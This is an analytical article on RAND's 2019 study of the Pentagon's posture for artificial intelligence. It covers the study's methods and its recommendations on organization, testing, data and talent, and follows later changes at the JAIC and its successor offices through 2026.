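# RAND's 2019 Study of the Pentagon's Readiness for AI: Its Advice on Organization, Talent, Experimentation and Data

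## What Congress asked for and how RAND carried out the study

In December 2019 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organization, published *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how ready the US Department of Defense (DoD) was to use artificial intelligence (AI). Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) looked at the department's organization, research, purchasing, data and workforce, judged it "significantly challenged" in every area, and made eleven recommendations. "Posture" here means how well placed the department is to build or buy AI, test it, field it and keep it working across the whole department, not only in pilots and demonstrations.

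DoD had funded AI research since the 1950s. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, urged its leaders to create a centralized, well-funded organization for applied research in AI and machine learning, comparable to the institutions that had secured the American lead in nuclear weapons. On 27 June 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed the memorandum that set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC).

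The JAIC's job went beyond applied research. It was to speed the delivery of AI tools, spread their effect through the department, and synchronize the AI work already under way in the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, which hold most of DoD's money and people. The memorandum directed every part of the department to coordinate with the JAIC on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. DoD's AI strategy, published in summary in February 2019, named the center its "focal point". The center was still very small. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, arrived about six months after the memorandum, and most of his staff were officers on six-month loan from the services.

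### The mandate

Congress addressed AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018. Section 238 required the secretary of defense to coordinate the department's AI work and to make one senior official responsible for it. Subsection (e) gave that official a year to complete a study and report to the defense committees.

The subsection required the study to review advances in AI and the department's "competitiveness" in the field. The study also had to recommend near-term steps to organize the department, to educate, recruit and retain talent, and to get the most from research spending. Congress also wanted proposals for department-wide data standards, incentives to share open training data, dealings with other agencies, and new legislation. The official had to consult experts in DoD, other agencies, advisory committees, universities and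 business.

In December 2018, before he formally became that senior official in October 2019, General Shanahan asked RAND's National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded center that DoD sponsors, for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" Section 238(e). FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report* called the result congressionally mandated and RAND an "independent auditor". This is broadly right, but the law did not name RAND; the JAIC chose it and sponsored the work.

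On 11 January 2019 the study's leader and other RAND staff met the congressional aides who had drafted the section, and the aides narrowed the task. They wanted RAND to examine whether DoD was set up to build and buy AI well, not to compare it with rival countries, as the word "competitiveness" had suggested. General Shanahan gave the same guidance. The aides also asked for a method that others could reuse for later technologies. They had plenty of catalogues of AI techniques and military uses and didn't want another, but they would welcome some "myth busting".

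The study did not measure whether the United States was ahead of China or behind it. Some coverage made this unclear. C4ISRNET, a defense technology outlet, described a contest in which rivals would benefit if the United States failed to lead, but that contest was part of the study's background.

At the start, the sponsor also excluded ethics from the study because the Defense Innovation Board was already drafting principles for military AI. The team began by assuming that DoD should scale AI rather than adopt a few useful tools, citing the premise of Section 238 and the Board's view that the technology was transformational. The study advises DoD on how to scale AI but does not argue that it should.

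### Six dimensions and three classes of use

The team declined to define AI. Congress had offered a definition in five parts and, in the same section, ordered the secretary to write another. When the researchers asked 21 interviewees whether a single DoD-wide definition would help, eleven said yes, six said no and four were unsure. Tarraf and colleagues instead asked what a department would need in order to handle any broad family of technologies that people might call AI, and settled on six dimensions:

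- Organization: the vision, strategy and resources at the top, and who holds which mandate and authority.
- Advancement: research, development and prototyping, together with the methods for checking that a system works.
- Adoption: buying, fielding and maintaining the technology, and rewriting doctrine and procedures to make use of it.
- Innovation: the internal culture, and the channels for bringing in outside ideas and people.
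- Data: the data themselves, the rules for collecting and using them, and the storage, computing and networks they need.
- Talent: the people who develop, buy, maintain and operate the systems, and how DoD recruits, keeps and promotes them.

Only the data dimension is specific to AI, so the method is reusable, as the aides wanted. The team at first separated advancement from adoption but reported on them together, because AI developers train a system, deploy it, learn from its users and train it again.

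A second scheme sorts the uses of AI by how hard they are to field. The difficulty depends on how far DoD controls the environment, how much data, computing power and bandwidth are available, how fast the system must respond, and how bad a failure would be. Enterprise AI is the easiest to field. An example is software that manages service members' health records, where conditions are stable and mistakes are mostly recoverable. Mission-support AI helps analysts and planners. Project Maven, which uses machine learning to help people sift drone video, is in this class because the cameras fly over a war zone but the processing happens in the United States. Operational AI works inside weapon systems such as the Patriot air defense system, against an adversary, at high speed and with little room for error. The team drew the three classes as overlapping circles and warned that the borders between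 them are not sharp.

The RAND team roughly estimated that, with steady investment from 2019, DoD could expect enterprise AI at scale within five years, most mission-support AI in five to ten, and most operational AI after more than ten. The five-year period ended at the end of 2024. The estimate predates the large language models of the 2020s, and the team cautioned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to foresee and that particular systems might arrive sooner.

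### Interviews, case studies and a closed annex

RAND began work on 21 December 2018. The report was due to Congress on 13 August 2019, but DoD obtained an extension to 26 November, which left about nine months of effective study time. RAND pursued four lines of work in parallel.

The largest set of interviews, 68 in all, was with federal officials. Fifty-nine took place within DoD, including at research laboratories, acquisition offices, personnel offices and the chief data officer's staff. The other nine were with bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the White House science office. A second set consisted of 25 interviews in industry and nine in academia. The companies were technology firms (Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palantir), four defense contractors, two consultancies, three investment banks and two hospitals. The researchers included the banks and hospitals because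 they thought that banks used AI across a range as broad as DoD's, and that hospitals, like DoD, had a patchwork of computer systems from many contractors.

The third line of research was six historical case studies. They covered DoD's own history with AI, its software development, its cyber workforce, the "offset strategy" of the 1970s (which used American electronics to counter Soviet numbers), the spread of drones after 2001, and Big Safari, an Air Force office that modifies reconnaissance aircraft quickly. RAND colleagues suggested cases, and the team picked six that together touched every dimension. The team did not compare the cases or use them to test a theory, so they serve as illustrations and warnings.

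Finally, RAND carried out a quantitative review of DoD's AI investments, using program-level figures from the department's budget requests for 2019 and 2020. The review's methods, findings and recommendations are all in an annex that the public cannot read.

Each interview lasted about an hour and followed a loose script that the team adapted to the interviewee. At least two researchers attended, one of them a dedicated note-taker. They did not record the interviews, so that people would speak freely, and they promised to name only organizations, not individuals.

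Afterwards the team sorted several hundred pages of notes with Dedoose, a program for labeling passages of text. The main interviewer first gave each passage a broad label, such as "data" or "talent". The lead researcher for that dimension then gathered the passages from all the interviews and assigned finer labels to separate what DoD was doing, what other organizations did, and what people thought DoD should do. The leads also wrote memos on themes that the labels had missed. Finally, the team openly used its judgment to decide which opinions were important and correct, and which lessons from a bank or a software company would carry over to a military department.

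### The verdict and the eleven recommendations

RAND found "some positive signs", but DoD was significantly challenged on all six dimensions. The strategy had no baselines or metrics, the JAIC lacked the authority its mission required, data were often missing or unusable, and the department had no clear way to identify and develop AI specialists. RAND's strategic recommendations (S) call for a major institutional shift, and its tactical ones (T) call for more local steps.

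| Label | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| S-1 | Match authority and resources to the mission of scaling AI |
| T-1 | The JAIC should write a five-year road map with baselines and metrics |
| T-2 | The central AI organization in each service should do the same |
| T-3 | The JAIC and its partners should review DoD-wide investments in AI once or twice a year |
| T-4 | The JAIC should hold a regular technical workshop on AI programs across DoD |
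| S-2 | Advance the science and practice of testing AI, with industry and academia |
| T-5 | Include a testing budget in every funded AI effort |
| T-6 | Connect AI researchers and developers with the people who will operate the systems |
| S-3 | Treat data as a critical resource: collect, curate, share and protect them |
| T-7 | The chief data officer should consider opening selected data sets to AI researchers |
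| S-4 | Make it easier for AI specialists to move in and out of DoD, and be more open about the work |

The two recommendations on testing, S-2 and T-5, address a problem that nobody inside or outside DoD had solved. The lead author, Danielle Tarraf, told FedScoop that many AI applications "are not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems".

### How much weight the evidence can bear

Outsiders can check only some of these findings. Anyone who reads the AI strategy's public summary can see that the strategy lacked metrics. But the findings that DoD's research organizations seldom talked to one another and that staff found data hard to obtain rest on notes that nobody outside the team can examine. The decision not to record the interviews was defensible, since the researchers were asking officials to criticize their own employer, but it means readers must rely on what the note-taker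 wrote down.

The coding adds to that dependence. Tarraf and colleagues reasoned that they need not worry about agreement between coders because one person assigned the finer labels for each dimension. Using a single coder helps consistency, but it leaves no way to know whether another careful reader would have found the same themes. The write-up also seldom gives counts, mostly using "some" for a view that came up in several interviews. Because the questions varied from person to person, even a count would be hard to interpret, so the interviews are better evidence that a problem existed than of how common it was.

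Limited access narrowed the sample, most of all in industry, where the team could not secure as many interviews as it wanted, including with defense contractors. Every company interviewed was large, so the findings about DoD's trouble contracting with start-ups come from other people's accounts. The researchers also left out the national laboratories, university-affiliated research centers and other federally funded centers like RAND's own. They list the intelligence community as omitted too, although they did one interview with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which belongs to it. The government interviews began on 3 April 2019 according to the main text and on 27 February according to the appendix, a discrepancy that does not affect the conclusions.

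With the annex closed, readers cannot learn what the team thought DoD was spending on AI, or whether the balance across the three classes made sense. The closure affects the rest of the study less, because the researchers kept the investment review largely separate and drew the public recommendations from the other three lines of work. T-3 is a partial exception, because it proposes reviews and offers the annex's analysis as a starting point for them.

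The JAIC commissioned the study, advised on its scope and heard interim progress reports. The study concluded, among other things, that the JAIC needed more authority. The JAIC's involvement doesn't show that this conclusion was wrong, and the study also criticized the center, reporting that it had no road map and that people across DoD did not understand its purpose. But the conclusion about authority most needs support from other sources, because it was the finding that best suited the sponsor.

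RAND did take precautions. Its survey specialists checked the interview scripts for questions that invited one-word answers. RAND gave the case-study authors material on research bias, told them to seek out critical sources, and had their early drafts informally peer reviewed. Three RAND colleagues and one outside reviewer, the former Pentagon acquisition chief Frank Kendall, reviewed the whole study. Two of the RAND reviewers, Philip Anton and Laura Werber, also appear in the acknowledgments for helping the project, Werber with advice on qualitative methods, so the internal review was not entirely detached. The mix of sources is probably the better protection, because bias in any one source matters less when the same obstacle appears in accounts from DoD staff, companies and the historical record.

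The RAND team faulted DoD for having no baselines but published no scale for its own six dimensions, a weakness that no reviewer could have fixed afterwards. "Significantly challenged" is a considered opinion with no number behind it, so a later assessor could not use it to calculate how much the department had changed.

The study came out on 17 December 2019, according to C4ISRNET. On 26 January 2021, RAND published a short brief, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), which restated the findings and all eleven recommendations. The brief included no new interviews. Although parts of it are in the present tense, it describes the JAIC and DoD's data as they stood in 2019.

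## Who should have authority over the Pentagon's AI work

RAND's criticism of the JAIC covered four things, and an office can have any of them without the others. Visibility means that people know what the office is for and that senior leaders hear from its director. Directive authority is the power to order other organizations to start, change or stop work, and budget authority is the power to steer their money. Long-term funding is a commitment to fund the office itself several years ahead.

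In 2019 the JAIC had neither directive nor budget authority. Its director had to track the initiatives that fell under the $15 million rule, but DoD interviewees told RAND that he could not redirect the money or halt a program that departed from the department's strategy. Tarraf and colleagues concluded that the JAIC could catalogue AI activities but doubted that this would do much to scale AI. The catalogue itself was unreliable because nobody had settled who decided whether a program counted as AI, and DoD's budgets did not separate out AI that was a small part of a larger system.

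The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) also had poor visibility, and interviewees disagreed about what it should be, sometimes within one organization. Some pictured a store of best practices, others a center of excellence for a narrow task such as testing standards, and others a field agency with considerable powers. RAND thought the problem was that DoD had not decided what it wanted from the JAIC, rather than a lack of publicity.

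RAND's evidence that the JAIC lacked money is much weaker than its evidence that the center lacked power over other organizations. Danielle Tarraf told FedScoop that the JAIC lacked the authorities "or resources" for its mission, but the team wrote in the study that it had no basis for judging whether the center's budget was large enough. That budget was growing fast, from an initial $93 million to a requested $268 million for fiscal 2020. The team worried about how far ahead the center could count on its money, and could not find out whether the JAIC could submit its own requests in DoD's multiyear budget process.

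Interviewees were more positive about the JAIC's planned platform, the Joint Common Foundation, than about its pilot projects. The platform was to offer data, reusable tools and standards to every part of DoD. Interviewees also wanted it to include a library of common algorithms, uniform rules for "sandboxes" (isolated environments for trying out software) and help getting permission to run new systems. Support varied widely for the pilots, called "National Mission Initiatives", which included predictive maintenance with Special Operations Command and disaster relief work that built on Project Maven.

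People can adopt a platform they want without being ordered to, so this contrast is some evidence against the need for more authority. It isn't conclusive, because the JAIC had only begun work on the platform and the interviewees were praising a plan. They also wanted the center to use "carrots and sticks" to make others share data, and it would need authority to use the sticks.

### The services and the laboratories

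Each service had its own AI body, and RAND struggled to learn what most of them could do.

| Service | Leader | What RAND could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Army | A brigadier general in Army Futures Command | Apparently modeled on the JAIC, with limited power to direct projects across the Army |
| Air Force | A captain, as co-leader | Helped to set up an AI accelerator at MIT; authority unclear |
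| Navy | A two-star admiral who was also chief of naval research | Worked on warfighting, training and corporate problems; mandate unclear |
| Marine Corps | A senior civilian | Sought prototypes and best practices; apparently had no instruction to work with the JAIC |

Tarraf and colleagues took the choice of a captain, a fairly junior officer, as a sign that the Air Force was not making a significant effort to centralize. The Army's task force had more senior backing, but it was in the command responsible for future combat, away from the business office where some of the Army's enterprise AI was likely to be. RAND's account of the Navy is inconsistent. The team wrote in a footnote that it could not confirm the Navy's task force existed, yet described its leader and work in an appendix.

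The services also had different priorities. The Army's public strategy focused on operational AI, while the Air Force's focused on data, infrastructure and other foundations. Neither strategy included metrics.

Research was no better organized. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, and the services' own laboratories coordinated mainly through personal relationships. Some interviewees thought this worked fairly well, while others said that information stayed within each organization. Interviewees were generally open to more formal channels if the laboratories gained something from taking part. They warned that formal coordination would fail if leaders simply imposed it or if it centralized research decisions.

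### The argument for S-1

RAND's case for S-1, its call to match authority and resources to the mission, rests on four premises:

1. DoD has made the JAIC the focal point of its AI work.
2. DoD needs a central, well-funded body to spread AI across the department.
3. It will need that body for years, because many military uses of AI are still far from wide deployment.
4. The body must be able to carry out all the tasks that DoD has given it.

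The JAIC could not synchronize programs that it had no power to change. DoD should therefore give the center that power or create another body that has it.

RAND's argument depends mostly on the need for a central body, and the support for that came mainly from industry. In companies that had spread AI widely, top leaders had ordered the change, typically through a central team, and had committed long-term funding. One interviewee said that centralizing at the start had been key to the company's success and that decentralizing too early would probably have hurt it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because RAND did not compare companies that centralized with similar ones that did not, and some firms already had AI skills spread through the organization before they created a central team. RAND itself said only that it saw "value in, if not strict necessity of," a centralized effort.

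Tarraf and colleagues offered two designs. Option 1 would give the JAIC directive authority and power over the services' AI budgets and workforce, which would probably require help from Congress. Under Option 2, each service would create or strengthen a central AI body with authority inside that service, and the JAIC director would chair a council with one AI leader from each service. DoD could do this without new legislation.

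Under both options, the JAIC director would speak at least once a year to the Deputy's Management Action Group, where senior civilians and officers consider the department's main resource questions. This hearing matters most under Option 2, because the JAIC council could not command anyone. At the hearing, the JAIC could argue that the deputy secretary should use the office's existing power to give the services orders.

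### Road maps, reviews and a workshop

RAND intended the four tactical recommendations on organization to apply whatever DoD did about S-1. In T-1, RAND recommends that the JAIC write a five-year road map. "Scale AI" is too vague a goal to plan around, so the center should choose a precise objective, break it into one-year goals and record where DoD stands at the start. Its metrics should cover adoption, infrastructure, training and talent as well as the technology. Companies told interviewers that such efforts usually fail because managers launch "pet projects" that fit no larger plan and are hard to expand. A road map would give the JAIC grounds for choosing one pilot over another. In T-2, RAND recommends the same for the services' AI bodies, once the services have made their mandates clear.

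RAND advised the JAIC to put enterprise AI first because commercial products already existed and the data and computing systems built for this work would later help with mission-support and operational AI. Technical staff in government judged enterprise AI the closest to deployment in 15 interviews, and they saw easy gains in all three classes of AI in only three interviews.

The interview notes also contain a good argument for a different order, which the team did not use in its recommendations. The easiest technology to build was not necessarily the easiest for DoD to adopt. One interviewee thought that operational AI might meet less red tape, because DoD's bureaucracy accepts changes to warfighting more readily than changes to business processes. Two others felt pressure from senior officers to work only on operational AI. RAND itself observed that cost savings may not motivate offices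 that lose any money they do not spend.

Under T-3, the JAIC would review AI investments with the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services, looking for gaps and for work to redirect. Without the authority that S-1 would give the JAIC, these reviews would produce only another catalogue. T-4, a regular workshop where the technical leads of AI programs could exchange results and learn from failures, would not require that authority. It would suit laboratories that wanted more contact but not central control.

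### The case against centralizing

Tarraf and colleagues raised the main political objection to Option 1, which was that a JAIC with control of service budgets would reverse part of a reform that had taken effect only in February 2018. In that reform, Congress broke up the office of the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics. It deliberately weakened the power of the secretary's staff over the services and returned much of the authority over purchasing to the services.

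RAND also conceded that the services' history and independence make DoD more like a conglomerate than a single large company. This weakens the case for centralizing more than the team acknowledged, because most of the evidence for it came from companies. RAND offered Option 2 in response to both points. It leaves the services in charge of their own programs and relies on the deputy secretary's existing powers. But it assumes that the services would give their AI bodies authority they had so far withheld, and RAND gave no reason to expect this.

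RAND never directly answered the researchers' warning about centralized decisions. The two positions are compatible if a central office controls platforms, standards and deployment money while the laboratories choose their own research. RAND did not specify that division, and a portfolio review with the power to redirect research funding could easily take that choice away from the laboratories.

If DoD rejected both options, RAND's more modest fallback was for the JAIC to set policy and standards and develop centers of excellence and best practices. The team expected this to bring some progress, but more slowly. It judged that centralizing these functions was probably necessary to scale AI but unlikely to be enough to scale it quickly.

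### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

Until the end of 2020, the JAIC reported to the department's chief information officer and had no authority to make its own purchases, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020). The center was already shifting its focus from its own AI projects to problems within the military services.

Congress changed its position in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 (U.S. Congress, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C*, 2021). Section 232 required the director to report to the deputy secretary "without intervening authority" for two years, or longer if the deputy chose. Congress also told the secretary to give the director access to the services' data and models and to assign AI responsibilities to at least one official in each military department. It deleted the subsection that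 had called for the study.

In Section 808 of the same act, Congress allowed the JAIC to award up to $75 million in new contracts in each fiscal year through 2025. It also promised the center at least ten staff for this work, drawn from DoD's existing personnel. Wifcon, a federal contracting website, reproduces the text in *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*.

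These provisions gave the JAIC visibility and the power to spend its own money, but did not let it stop a service's program or move a service's funds, so Congress did not adopt Option 1. The new reporting line went further than the annual hearing that RAND had proposed, and the officials in the military departments somewhat resemble the service AI leaders in Option 2. This resemblance does not prove that RAND influenced Congress. The two sections do not mention RAND, and Congress was also hearing from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which it had created in the same 2018 act that ordered the study.

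The JAIC held its new position for only about a year. DoD merged it with the chief data officer's organization, the Defense Digital Service and an analytics office to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO reached initial operating status by 1 February 2022, according to the DoD Inspector General (2024). Its functions include leading DoD's strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI and working to remove barriers to their adoption, which is close to RAND's fallback option.

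The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, soon found problems like those RAND had described. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) faulted DoD's AI strategies for gaps such as incomplete descriptions of the resources needed. DoD had also issued no guidance clearly defining who was responsible for what. The JAIC had not commissioned this audit, so it independently supports RAND's findings about weak strategy and unclear roles. It provides less evidence on whether a central office needs power over the services' budgets.

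The JAIC's first inventory of AI projects, from April 2021, was incomplete, though it came nearly three years after the center's founding memorandum. It left out classified projects and any that DoD funded through operations and maintenance accounts, because the department could not yet track AI spending in that detail. The inventory listed 215 projects for the Navy, 80 for the Air Force and 33 for the Marine Corps, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). Procurement money paid for only about 39 of the Navy's projects, which suggests that most were still some way from large-scale purchase.

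Congress continued to make changes similar to those RAND had advised. In the fiscal 2022 act, it told DoD to alter the Joint Common Foundation so that DoD components could contract more easily with AI companies, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*. It also asked for performance objectives and metrics for AI in enterprise functions such as human resources and health care. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2024 AI Provisions* reports that Congress later raised the CDAO's annual contracting limit to $125 million and extended it through 2029. That figure is somewhat uncertain because the wiki lists a Senate provision alongside enacted ones.

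In 2023, GAO found that DoD still had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI, although many of its organizations were already acquiring it. In a 2026 review, GAO recommended that DoD require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, and the department agreed. RAND had proposed the T-4 workshop partly to preserve such lessons.

In 2025 the department moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, so the office no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts warned this could bury the AI work. Andrew Mapes, who was then the office's acting principal deputy and so not a neutral judge, said the move had helped it work faster because the department was bringing its innovation offices together under one official. By RAND's reasoning the move was a step backward,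 because the deputy secretary could give the services orders. Mapes could still be right if the under secretary uses the combined offices' influence to support AI.

Two other innovation leaders would begin reporting directly to the defense secretary, according to a source cited by Vincent (2026) in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*. One was the new head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the other was helping to direct a new effort on autonomous warfare.

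On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) links the change to President Trump's order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence". Existing programs were to continue, but the office became less visible to the public. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website named only two leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who directed the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence.

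### RAND's forecasts in 2026

RAND expected the JAIC to keep its central role for ten years or more, until AI had spread through the department. The JAIC ended in a merger after about three and a half years, long before that point. But DoD has had a central AI office continuously since 2018, so RAND's forecast that it would need one has held so far. The department has repeatedly changed the office's name, duties and place in the hierarchy.

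RAND's 2019 forecast of up to five years for enterprise AI looks somewhat early on the best available figures. GenAI.mil, which gives DoD staff access to commercial AI tools such as Google's Gemini, had only 80,000 users in December 2025. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million, in a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to the Pentagon technology chief's figures in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Staff have used such tools to draft personnel evaluations and award citations. By this measure, use became widespread within months, but about a year and a half after RAND's window closed.

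The comparison is loose because RAND was thinking mainly of systems that DoD would adapt to particular jobs and train on its own data. A general-purpose chatbot needs much less of that preparation. The number of users also does not show how much work the tools do, or whether AI has spread through the finance, personnel and health systems that RAND considered.

RAND expected most mission-support AI to be deployed at scale between the end of 2024 and the end of 2029. The Maven Smart System fits that timeline well. Vincent reports that adoption and investment surged across the military in 2026, after DoD's leaders ordered that Maven become a program of record, with an established place in the department's plans and budget. Maven also supports command and control, so it is moving toward operational use sooner than RAND expected for most operational AI, though RAND allowed for early exceptions.

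RAND expected most operational AI to arrive after 2029, so it is too early to judge that forecast. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put more tools on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Making a model available on a classified network is much less than building AI into weapon systems across the force.

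## Finding AI talent and testing AI with its users

In 2019 DoD could not count its AI specialists because it had no job classification for them. Tarraf and colleagues found them scattered among operations researchers, program analysts, scientists, software developers and engineers. The services' laboratories informally tracked staff with relevant skills, but nobody did so for the whole department. The Army and Navy were considering a separate AI specialty for service members, but the Air Force and Marine Corps were not.

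When discussing AI talent, officials who did not work with AI tended to talk about cyber staff, whom DoD had spent five years reclassifying. Others treated data scientists as equivalent to AI experts. The RAND team objected to treating cyber staff as a substitute. Some companies were retraining software engineers to develop machine-learning systems, but the team thought this would not make them experts. Data scientists were also scarce, and one interviewee put the Army's total at fewer than 500.

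Interviewees also said that the services had not clearly laid out technical careers for specialists in uniform, and that officers who chose such careers had limited chances of promotion. They thought this was ingrained in military culture and would be hard to change.

### Building AI or buying it

Officials disagreed about what DoD needed AI specialists to do. Some wanted the services to develop operational AI themselves. Others thought that contractors were better placed to develop AI and that DoD should hire people who understood both AI and purchasing. They admitted that few people did.

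Companies described four broad kinds of AI talent, all of them in short supply. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that building and buying call for significantly different skills, but did not work out the mix for each. It would probably look something like this:

| Kind of talent | If DoD builds a system | If DoD buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with doctorate-level training | Choose or invent the methods | A few, to check vendors' claims |
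| Machine-learning developers | Many, to train and retrain models | Mostly on the vendor's staff |
| Application developers | Turn models into usable software | Fit the product to DoD's own systems |
| Product or project managers | Coordinate developers and users | Set requirements and oversee the vendor |

Buying would therefore move much of the development work outside DoD, but the department would still need people who could tell a good product from a bad one. RAND concluded that DoD needed both technical and managerial specialists whichever route it chose.

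### The case for permeability

In S-4, RAND advises DoD to "embrace permeability" and an appropriate level of openness. Permeability means that staff can move easily among active-duty, reserve and civilian jobs in DoD, and jobs in universities or industry, "within a meaningful career trajectory that builds on and rewards previous experience".

Permeability differs from more familiar remedies because it concerns careers. Faster hiring shortens the wait for a first job at DoD, higher pay makes that job more attractive, and training turns existing staff into specialists. None of these does much for an engineer who has left DoD for a company and wants to return at a level that reflects what they learned there.

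Companies told RAND that AI specialists expected to change roles or employers every two to four years. DoD careers are longer and follow set steps, so the department will miss many good candidates if it looks for people who want to stay. It also cannot match industry salaries. Universities had the same problem and kept AI researchers by offering half-time posts and multi-year industry sabbaticals.

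Interviewees in government, industry and universities thought DoD's mission and difficult technical problems would attract specialists. But people are unlikely to be drawn to work that nobody is allowed to describe to them, so S-4 also calls for openness. RAND saw some benefit in turnover, because people who return from industry bring newer skills.

The claim about the mission is the weakest part of this argument, because it rests mostly on interviewees' opinions about what would attract other people. They had one encouraging example in the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists that had recruited top people despite lower pay. The JAIC, however, had many applicants for policy jobs and few for technical ones. Some interviewees also thought that DoD's public image put off researchers and companies.

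### Where a career stalls

Suppose a machine-learning engineer leaves a technology company to work on drone video for DoD. The department can hire the engineer as a Highly Qualified Expert, a category for civilians with unusual skills, but the whole department can have only a limited number of them. Security clearance and other procedures may then delay the engineer's access to the data the job requires.

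After three years the engineer goes back to industry but joins the reserves to stay involved. DoD policy supports such moves in principle, and recent changes in the law allow the services to commission civilians directly as officers. But without an AI specialty, personnel records might list the engineer under cyber or operations research, and a commander looking for AI skills might never find them.

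If the engineer later wants to serve full time, the poor promotion prospects of technical officers become a problem. The Air Force's Education with Industry program sends people to companies, but only if they already work for the Air Force as service members or civilian staff. Each existing route allows for one move, but the engineer would have difficulty making several and having each job count toward the next.

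Personnel officials saw no urgent need to change policy. They pointed to the Cyber Excepted Service, which has more flexible rules for hiring civilians, and to the new powers to recruit officers from civilian life. They also thought existing pay incentives were enough. RAND replied that some permeability existed in theory, but that its interviews and recent testimony left it unclear whether the measures could do enough at scale.

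That is a cautious reply, and RAND gave no figures on how often the services used these powers for AI specialists. The officials may well have been right that DoD already had the legal authority it needed. But most of the measures they cited help people join DoD or pay them more once they arrive, and don't address the engineer's later moves. S-4 doesn't address them either. It names no program, responsible office or deadline, so it is hard to say what would count as carrying it out.

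### What RAND left out about training

Congress had asked how DoD could "educate, recruit, and retain" talent. RAND made no recommendation devoted to education, and its interviewees spent relatively little time on it. Some wanted better training programs but were unsure how the services could create or expand them. One suggested sending fewer people to the National Defense University and more to industry. Others thought middle managers were holding AI back and needed to understand it better.

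The Defense Innovation Board's *Campaign for an AI Ready Force*, from October 2019, went much further. Three of its six recommendations were about the workforce. The Board wanted an official in the defense secretary's office to oversee the AI workforce, a strategic workforce plan like the one for cyber staff, and an education strategy for every level of the department. The secretary would hold each part of DoD accountable for carrying out that strategy.

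The Board also included a model of seven types of worker, which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had developed with the Board and the JAIC. The three technical types are AI experts, AI developers, and deployment specialists who install and maintain systems. The others are end users, tactical leaders, strategic leaders, and support staff such as lawyers and contracting officers. This model is broader than RAND's four kinds of talent, which cover only the people who make AI or manage its production.

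The two approaches differ most over developers. Under the model's assumption that a developer needs training roughly equivalent to an associate's or bachelor's degree, the government could train many of its own. It would then depend less on a small number of universities and companies that might not always be willing to work with it. Permeability would not reduce this dependence, because it relies on outside employers to supply people and take them back. Permeability makes more sense for experts, whom DoD would struggle to train itself. The Board warned that neither recruitment nor training would work unless staff also had usable data, adequate computing and a suitable organization.

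### The workforce after 2019

DoD still could not identify its whole AI workforce four years after the RAND study. A December 2023 GAO review found that the department had defined AI work roles and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist. But it had not decided who would be responsible for entering the roles in its personnel systems, creating a qualification program and updating its guidance, and it had no timetable for this work. GAO wrote that DoD could not effectively assess its AI workforce or forecast its needs until the work was finished.

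In August 2024 DoD gave GAO a plan to label the roles by September 2026 and complete the remaining steps by March 2027, but said it needed more money to carry out the plan fully. As of September 2025 GAO had heard nothing further and still listed the recommendations as open. DoD's plans also still used inconsistent terms, with "innovation workforce" in some places and "digital talent" in others.

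The Army moved faster with its own officers. It created a specialty for AI and machine learning, called 49B, on 31 October 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Serving officers could apply in January and February 2026, and the Army planned to reclassify the first group by the end of September 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025), officers in the specialty will receive graduate-level training and practical experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems.

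The new specialty directly addresses RAND's complaint that the services could not track AI talent. It does less for permeability, since the first applicants had to be serving officers. Its effect on promotion will take years to judge.

The Marine Corps' efforts were much smaller. It chose seven people for two AI fellowships in December 2025 (U.S. Marine Corps, *2026.1 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results*, 2025) and three more in June 2026 (U.S. Marine Corps, *FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results*, 2026).

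### Executives in uniform

The Army is experimenting with permeability between industry and the military through Detachment 201, a reserve unit for senior technology executives. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time advisers on targeted projects. The first four joined as lieutenant colonels in June 2025: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company.

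Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides for *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). They strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticized how the Army had introduced the scheme. Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI development, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the commissioning ceremony. Several officials warned that later deals with the executives' companies would look like favoritism. Army spokesman Steve Warren replied that the new officers would not make purchasing decisions.

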